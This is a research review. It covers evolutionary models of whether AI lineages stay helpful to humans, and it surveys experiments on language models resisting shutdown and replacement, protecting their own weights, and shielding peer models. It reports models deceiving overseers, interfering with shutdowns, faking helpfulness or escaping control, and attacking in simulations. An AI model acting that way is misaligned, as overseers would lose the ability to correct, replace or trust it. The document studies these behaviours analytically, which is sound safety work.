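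Suppose c is 0.1, humans restore only aligned instances, and a lineage goes through 19 normal cycles and one failure. If all its instances are self-directed, the failure wipes it out. If all are aligned, it survives the failure intact but loses 10% of its growth in each normal cycle, which leaves 0.9¹⁹, or 14%, of the size it could otherwise have reached. If half are aligned, it loses half its instances in the failure but only 5% of its growth in each normal cycle, which leaves 0.5 × 0.95¹⁹, or 19%.

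The mixed lineage does best, like a desert plant whose seeds germinate in different years. Its aligned instances reproduce less in normal cycles, but humans restore those same instances after a failure, so they are not dying for their copies.

If humans help only by restoring instances, the share of aligned instances with the highest long-run growth is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a/h)/(2s − 1)

Here h is how much an instance recovers with human help, and a is how much it recovers without it. The formula applies when s is above 1/2, and a result below 0 or above 1 means that none or all of the instances should be aligned. With p = 0.05 and c = 0.1, it gives these results:

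| Accuracy of human restoration (s) | AI's own recovery relative to human help (a/h) | Best share of aligned instances |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 95% | 0 | 45% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 31% |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0 |

With these values, selection stops favouring help to humans once accuracy falls to about 74%. If humans restored all instances equally, a self-directed instance would get the same protection without helping. So selection would not favour a lineage merely for benefiting humanity in general. A lineage that made people richer, and so better able to maintain all AI systems, would make the sacrifice while its competitors shared the benefit. The death instruction in Avida failed for a similar reason when every neighbour benefited.

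Humans could also reward aligned instances in normal cycles. If the reward increases an instance's reproduction by a fraction B, selection favours full alignment when (2s − 1)B is at least c. With 90% accuracy (s = 0.9) and c = 0.1, a reward of 12.5% is enough. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with 2s − 1 in place of relatedness. The resemblance is only mathematical, since the humans and AIs need not share inherited information.

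### How the advantage disappears

In one version of the model, an AI lineage can invest resources either in helping humans or in its own means of recovery. Selection favours whichever gives more protection for the same resources, so a small technical improvement in recovery can cause the lineage to suddenly stop helping humans altogether.

Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If humans can restore only a fixed number of instances, each instance can expect less help as the AI population grows, so its own ability to recover matters more. Lo and Zhao prove that alignment eventually disappears for good if the population can keep growing without human help. In the model, AIs cannot drive humans to extinction if they cannot restore themselves at all and human help declines with the human population, because a decline in humans would leave the AIs less able to recover from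 failures and shrink their influence.

Humans may also stop distinguishing between helpful and unhelpful AIs. Checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits, each person does better by leaving the work to others. Lo and Zhao model this as selection between two inherited types of human. Companies and governments can change their policies much faster than human populations evolve, so this part of the model is more useful as an illustration of the incentive than as a forecast.

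Even if selection favours some alignment, there may be too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values for accuracy, cost and other quantities from ranges they chose as illustrations. They assumed that there are no rewards in normal cycles and that AIs cannot restore themselves. Only 2.4% of the combinations gave a large enough share of aligned instances. When they changed four of the ranges to favour alignment, the figure rose to 99.7%. Neither figure is a probability that humanity will survive, because the ranges are illustrative and Lo and Zhao have no record of suitable failures from which to estimate p.

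### When all copies make the same choice

The mixed strategy requires instances of the same lineage to behave differently. Identical cells in Goldsby's digital multicells did this by responding to messages and to their positions. But copies of an AI model might coordinate, or make the same choice because they share weights. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao examine the extreme case in which all instances of a lineage take the same action in each cycle.

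The lineage can then no longer protect itself by keeping some instances of each type. Apart from exact ties, selection favours either full alignment or none. When humans only restore instances, full alignment has the higher growth rate if

p ln[(sh + a)/((1 − s)h + a)] + (1 − p) ln(1 − c) > 0

The first part is the gain from better restoration after a failure, and the second is the loss from helping humans in normal cycles. With p = 0.05, c = 0.1 and AIs unable to restore themselves, the sum is positive only when s is above about 88%. At 95% accuracy, independent instances would be 45% aligned and coordinated ones 100%. At 80% accuracy, independent instances would be 18% aligned and coordinated ones 0%.

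Close coordination among copies can increase their help to humans when humans reward it accurately, but it can also end that help sooner as the AIs become more autonomous. When rewards are perfectly accurate, independent instances keep some alignment until their own ability to recover reaches 53% of what human help provides, while coordinated instances keep some only until it reaches about 16%.

### Penalties imposed by human breeders

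Lo and Zhao also model a situation closer to domestication, in which humans limit the reproduction of instances they judge to be self-directed. A lineage can respond by helping humans, or by spending resources to appear helpful or to reproduce outside human control. In their example, real help uses 10% of a lineage's resources, appearing helpful uses 15% and escape uses 20%. Humans misjudge 10% of the instances that use neither form of evasion.

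Real help then wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's offspring. With a lighter penalty, lineages that ignore humans grow faster. A heavier penalty hurts helpful instances that humans misjudge, so lineages that spend resources on looking helpful without helping grow faster. With a 90% penalty, for example, lineages that really help reach 81.9% of the maximum growth, while those that fake it reach 85%. A breeder who punishes more severely without judging more accurately may therefore select for deception.

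Alignment that breeders have established may also disappear after they lose control. If helping takes 5% of a lineage's resources and humans no longer favour helpful instances, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value over 50 AI generations, or roughly one human generation. The decline can be much slower if humans keep preferentially restoring helpful instances. In three sets of simulations by Lo and Zhao, the share of aligned behaviour averaged at least 87% over the first human generation, although selection would eventually reduce it to between 20% and 48%.

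## Tests of what current AI systems try to preserve

Researchers have begun to test whether language models protect a running instance, their weights, their values or other models, or whether they only try to finish a task. These models learn to predict text and can act as agents when a program carries out the commands they write. Many of the models tested date from 2025, and companies have since released stronger ones.

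### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

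The original set-up contains two conflicting instructions, because a model that lets itself be shut down cannot finish the problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each condition. In this test, the model complied only if it asked for the next problem immediately.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
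| Shutdown message partway through the task | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The added threat to the model's weights made no difference. There were no failures in 1,000 runs, so the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clarified instructions and in the version without a conflict, over 500 runs each.

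However, the models may not have treated the threat as real. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply under the original set-up, its written reasoning considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With the advance instruction, this rose to 89% of the remaining failures.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post said the results still fit the argument from goals, because staying on helps a model finish the maths and a clear order outweighs that reason. Someone who replied accepted this for the task at hand but saw no evidence of a general tendency to stay on. The distinction would matter less for an AI with a long-running goal, since it would always have unfinished work and so a reason to stay on.

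*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports a related Google DeepMind finding from March 2026 about earlier tests in which models schemed to avoid shutdown. The prompts in those tests had often stressed how important the goal was, and without that language the risk of scheming dropped to almost nothing.

### Replacement by a newer model

A model's training may have taught it to say it doesn't want to survive, so asking it reveals little. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) instead looked for inconsistent decisions. They generated 1,000 scenarios, each with test scores for a deployed AI system and a candidate that was usually slightly better. Each of 23 models judged every scenario twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the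 share of scenarios in which a model rejected the upgrade in the deployed role but recommended it in the candidate role.

The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and exceeded 40% in 13 of the 23 models. As a control, the models also judged the scenarios as outsiders. They mostly agreed with these neutral verdicts when deciding as the candidate but often disagreed when deciding as the deployed system, particularly in the case of the most inconsistent models. The inconsistency therefore came mainly from resistance to replacement.

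This resistance was weaker when the new system was related to the old one. In one Qwen model, the rate fell from 76.6% to 67.9% when the prompt described the newcomer as a fine-tuned version of the old system. In a test with real product names and scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had better scores than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

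This looks like a preference for the model's own lineage, but Migliarini and colleagues could not tell whether it came from deliberate tuning or from what the models had learned about product families. A low rate is also hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any challenger, including some with lower scores, so it may have been deferring rather than weighing the evidence. A model may also argue for whichever side its prompt assigns without preferring either outcome.

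### What a model counts as itself

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, separated the possibilities more directly. They trained five versions of each of five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each version of a model learned to describe itself as something different: its weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each trained on 1,200 short exchanges that stated what "I" refers to and when it ends. The researchers removed anything that expressed a desire, an intention or a value judgment.

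They then asked each version to choose in hypothetical scenarios, sampled 64 answers per scenario, and compared the answers with those of the untrained models. Training made each version more likely to reject a change that would end whatever it identified with. The increase was 52 percentage points for the instance, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Resistance to other changes fell more often than it rose.

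In another scenario, a maintainer proposed to end the model's process, delete its parameters and give its work to a substitute:

| What the model identifies with | Approves an identical substitute | Approves an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47% | 58% |
| Instance | 11% | 5% |
| Weights | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 84% | 13% |

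The version that identified with its weights usually accepted deletion when the same weights continued elsewhere. The version that identified with its instance rejected both this substitute and an unrelated one, because its process would end either way. A test that offered only the unrelated substitute would have made the two versions look much alike.

Accepting deletion did not make the models easier to control in every respect. Untrained models approved copying themselves for no practical benefit in 15% of cases, compared with 42% to 53% for the versions that identified with something copyable. Hao and Ho also let the models configure a more capable successor for which the operator had set the requirements. The untrained models made it follow the operator in 96% of cases, while the versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it a continuation of themselves in 43%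 to 48%.

Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* also distinguishes values from continued operation. It treats pretending to agree with training, to keep existing preferences, as a different stage of behaviour from resisting replacement.

These results show that a few statements about identity can change which losses a model opposes, but not what commercial models identify with. Fewer than 1% of the untrained models' answers called an identical deployment "me". The models also chose among written options rather than taking actions, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once.

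### Protecting other models

Potter and colleagues tested whether models would protect each other. According to Kahn, they gave seven models jobs at a fictional company, such as evaluating another model or managing the files that held its weights. If the model did its job faithfully, the company would shut down the other model. The instructions did not include preventing the shutdown.

All seven models protected the other model at significant rates, and some deceived their overseers or interfered with the shutdown to do so. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a model it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro saved another model's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused the task, calling it unethical. Gemini 3 Pro also protected itself more often when it knew of a peer model, acting against its own shutdown in 31% of trials, compared with 1% when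 it did not.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* replicated the study with five of the models. It used 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and working relationship, although its table of settings lists 100. Protection again tended to increase when the two models had worked well together. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20.

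As a control, the replication replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested showed no significant difference between protecting humans and protecting AIs. With 50 runs on each side, the test could easily have missed a real difference of 10 or 15 points, but the result still counts against a strong loyalty to other AIs as such. It also does not support a comparison with kin selection, because the conditions varied how well the model and the other AI had worked together, not whether they shared weights.

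Greater capability had no consistent effect on protection. Protection generally declined with size among five Qwen models, though not steadily. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

### Simulated worlds with scarce energy

Other researchers have placed language models in worlds like those of the neural-network foragers. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes agents that live on a 30 × 30 grid. They spend energy whenever they move or wait, and die when it runs out. They can gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt contains these rules but no instruction to survive.

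In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. The researchers tried eight models, then repeated the test with an added sentence that called the agent a player in a simulation game. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared | Shared, "game" prompt |
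|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |

The other four models never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o may have behaved differently under the "game" prompt because it had a genuine survival instinct in the original condition. But with six trials, chance would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. If the difference is real, it could equally mean that GPT-4o plays different characters in different stories. The standard prompt lists killing as an option and asks the agents to describe their "thoughts and feelings", which could encourage either performance.

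In another test, agents had instructions to collect treasure to the north. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. When the path crossed lethal poison, four complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. But the agents that entered the poison got only about half as far as those on the safe path, so they apparently died before reaching the treasure. An agent may therefore have turned back because the task looked impossible rather than because it valued its life.

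The type of competition also affects how agents behave. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9% to 14% of actions when agents could die, even at moderate pressure. There were no attacks when all agents survived but competed for mates. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) assigned each agent a moral type. Parents with a kin-focused type sometimes gave nearly all their health points to their offspring, while selfish parents kept resources for themselves. The parents' sacrifice followed from their assigned types, so it is not evidence that selection produced the behavior.

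### Explaining the behaviour

Persistence at an assigned task best explains the shutdown results, since the resistance disappeared when Google DeepMind removed the conflict between shutdown and the task. It explains less well why models protected other models. Dawn Song, who led that research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress completing a goal, and doing the task faithfully would have led to the other model's shutdown.

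Imitation of human text could explain more of the cases. People write constantly about avoiding death, defending colleagues and sacrificing themselves for their children, and a model that learns to predict this writing may reproduce those choices. Masumori and Ikegami favour this explanation. It also helps explain the experiment by Hao and Ho, whose training text specified when a self ends but never described ending as bad, because the models had presumably already learned to associate the two. But human text contains both selfish and generous characters, so imitation is little help in predicting a model's behaviour unless one knows which character the prompt brings out.

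Role-play supplies that missing part, and it fits the effects of the "game" sentence and the assigned roles. The behaviour can still do harm, because a model playing a character can copy or delete any real files it controls. Safety training may also contribute, if models extend a rule against harming people to other AIs. This would fit Claude Haiku's refusals and the similar treatment of AIs and human employees.

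A learned drive would be a stable tendency to preserve something across many tasks and roles. Training can produce at least part of this. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short answers about what a shutdown would lose, such as unfinished work. The researchers tested them in 36 new scenarios of up to eight turns, and examples that explained why continued operation matters had the strongest effect. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because the model argued clearly for staying on, but it did not refuse or deceive anyone. No experiment in this section shows that ordinary training has produced such a drive, and the large effects of small changes in wording are evidence against a strong one.

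### Evidence that would bear on evolution

Developers trained these language models on text and then adjusted their behaviour. The models did not descend from programs that copied themselves under selection for survival, so their behaviour neither confirms nor refutes the evolutionary results. Even in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, where agents die and reproduce, all agents in a population run the same model with the same basic instructions, so selection has no inherited differences in behaviour to act on.

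*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes populations of 20 agents that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but had different standing instructions. The agents solved arithmetic problems for payment over 25 rounds. When one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using an altered copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent knew the payment rule or received feedback.

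In ten runs of a market that fined wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In ten runs of a market that charged for the length of answers but not for mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because the surviving instructions told agents to skip their working. In a control without selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the increase was not statistically significant. On average, 1.3 of the 20 original lineages survived in the market that charged for length, compared with 6.7 in the control. The agents could not resist removal or give up their place for a relative, so the experiment shows selection among lineages but does not test self-preservation.

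Language models can also inherit more than their instructions. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), each small model writes out a program that trains its offspring, and errors in the writing act as mutations. In a population of 100, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% over 16 generations. In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how few resources they used to replicate. A mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent places, but its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

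To test self-sacrifice, researchers could let agents in a market like Pilgrim's stop early and pass their remaining money to another agent. The money would go to a close relative in some populations, go to a random agent in others, and disappear in the rest. As in the Avida experiments on cell death, the theory predicts that stopping early will spread mainly where relatives benefit enough. Researchers would also need populations without selection, because the model that rewrites the instructions may favour generous or selfish wording. Some agents would probably give their money away in the first round, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its energy, so only a change over later generations, compared with the controls, would be evidence of selection.
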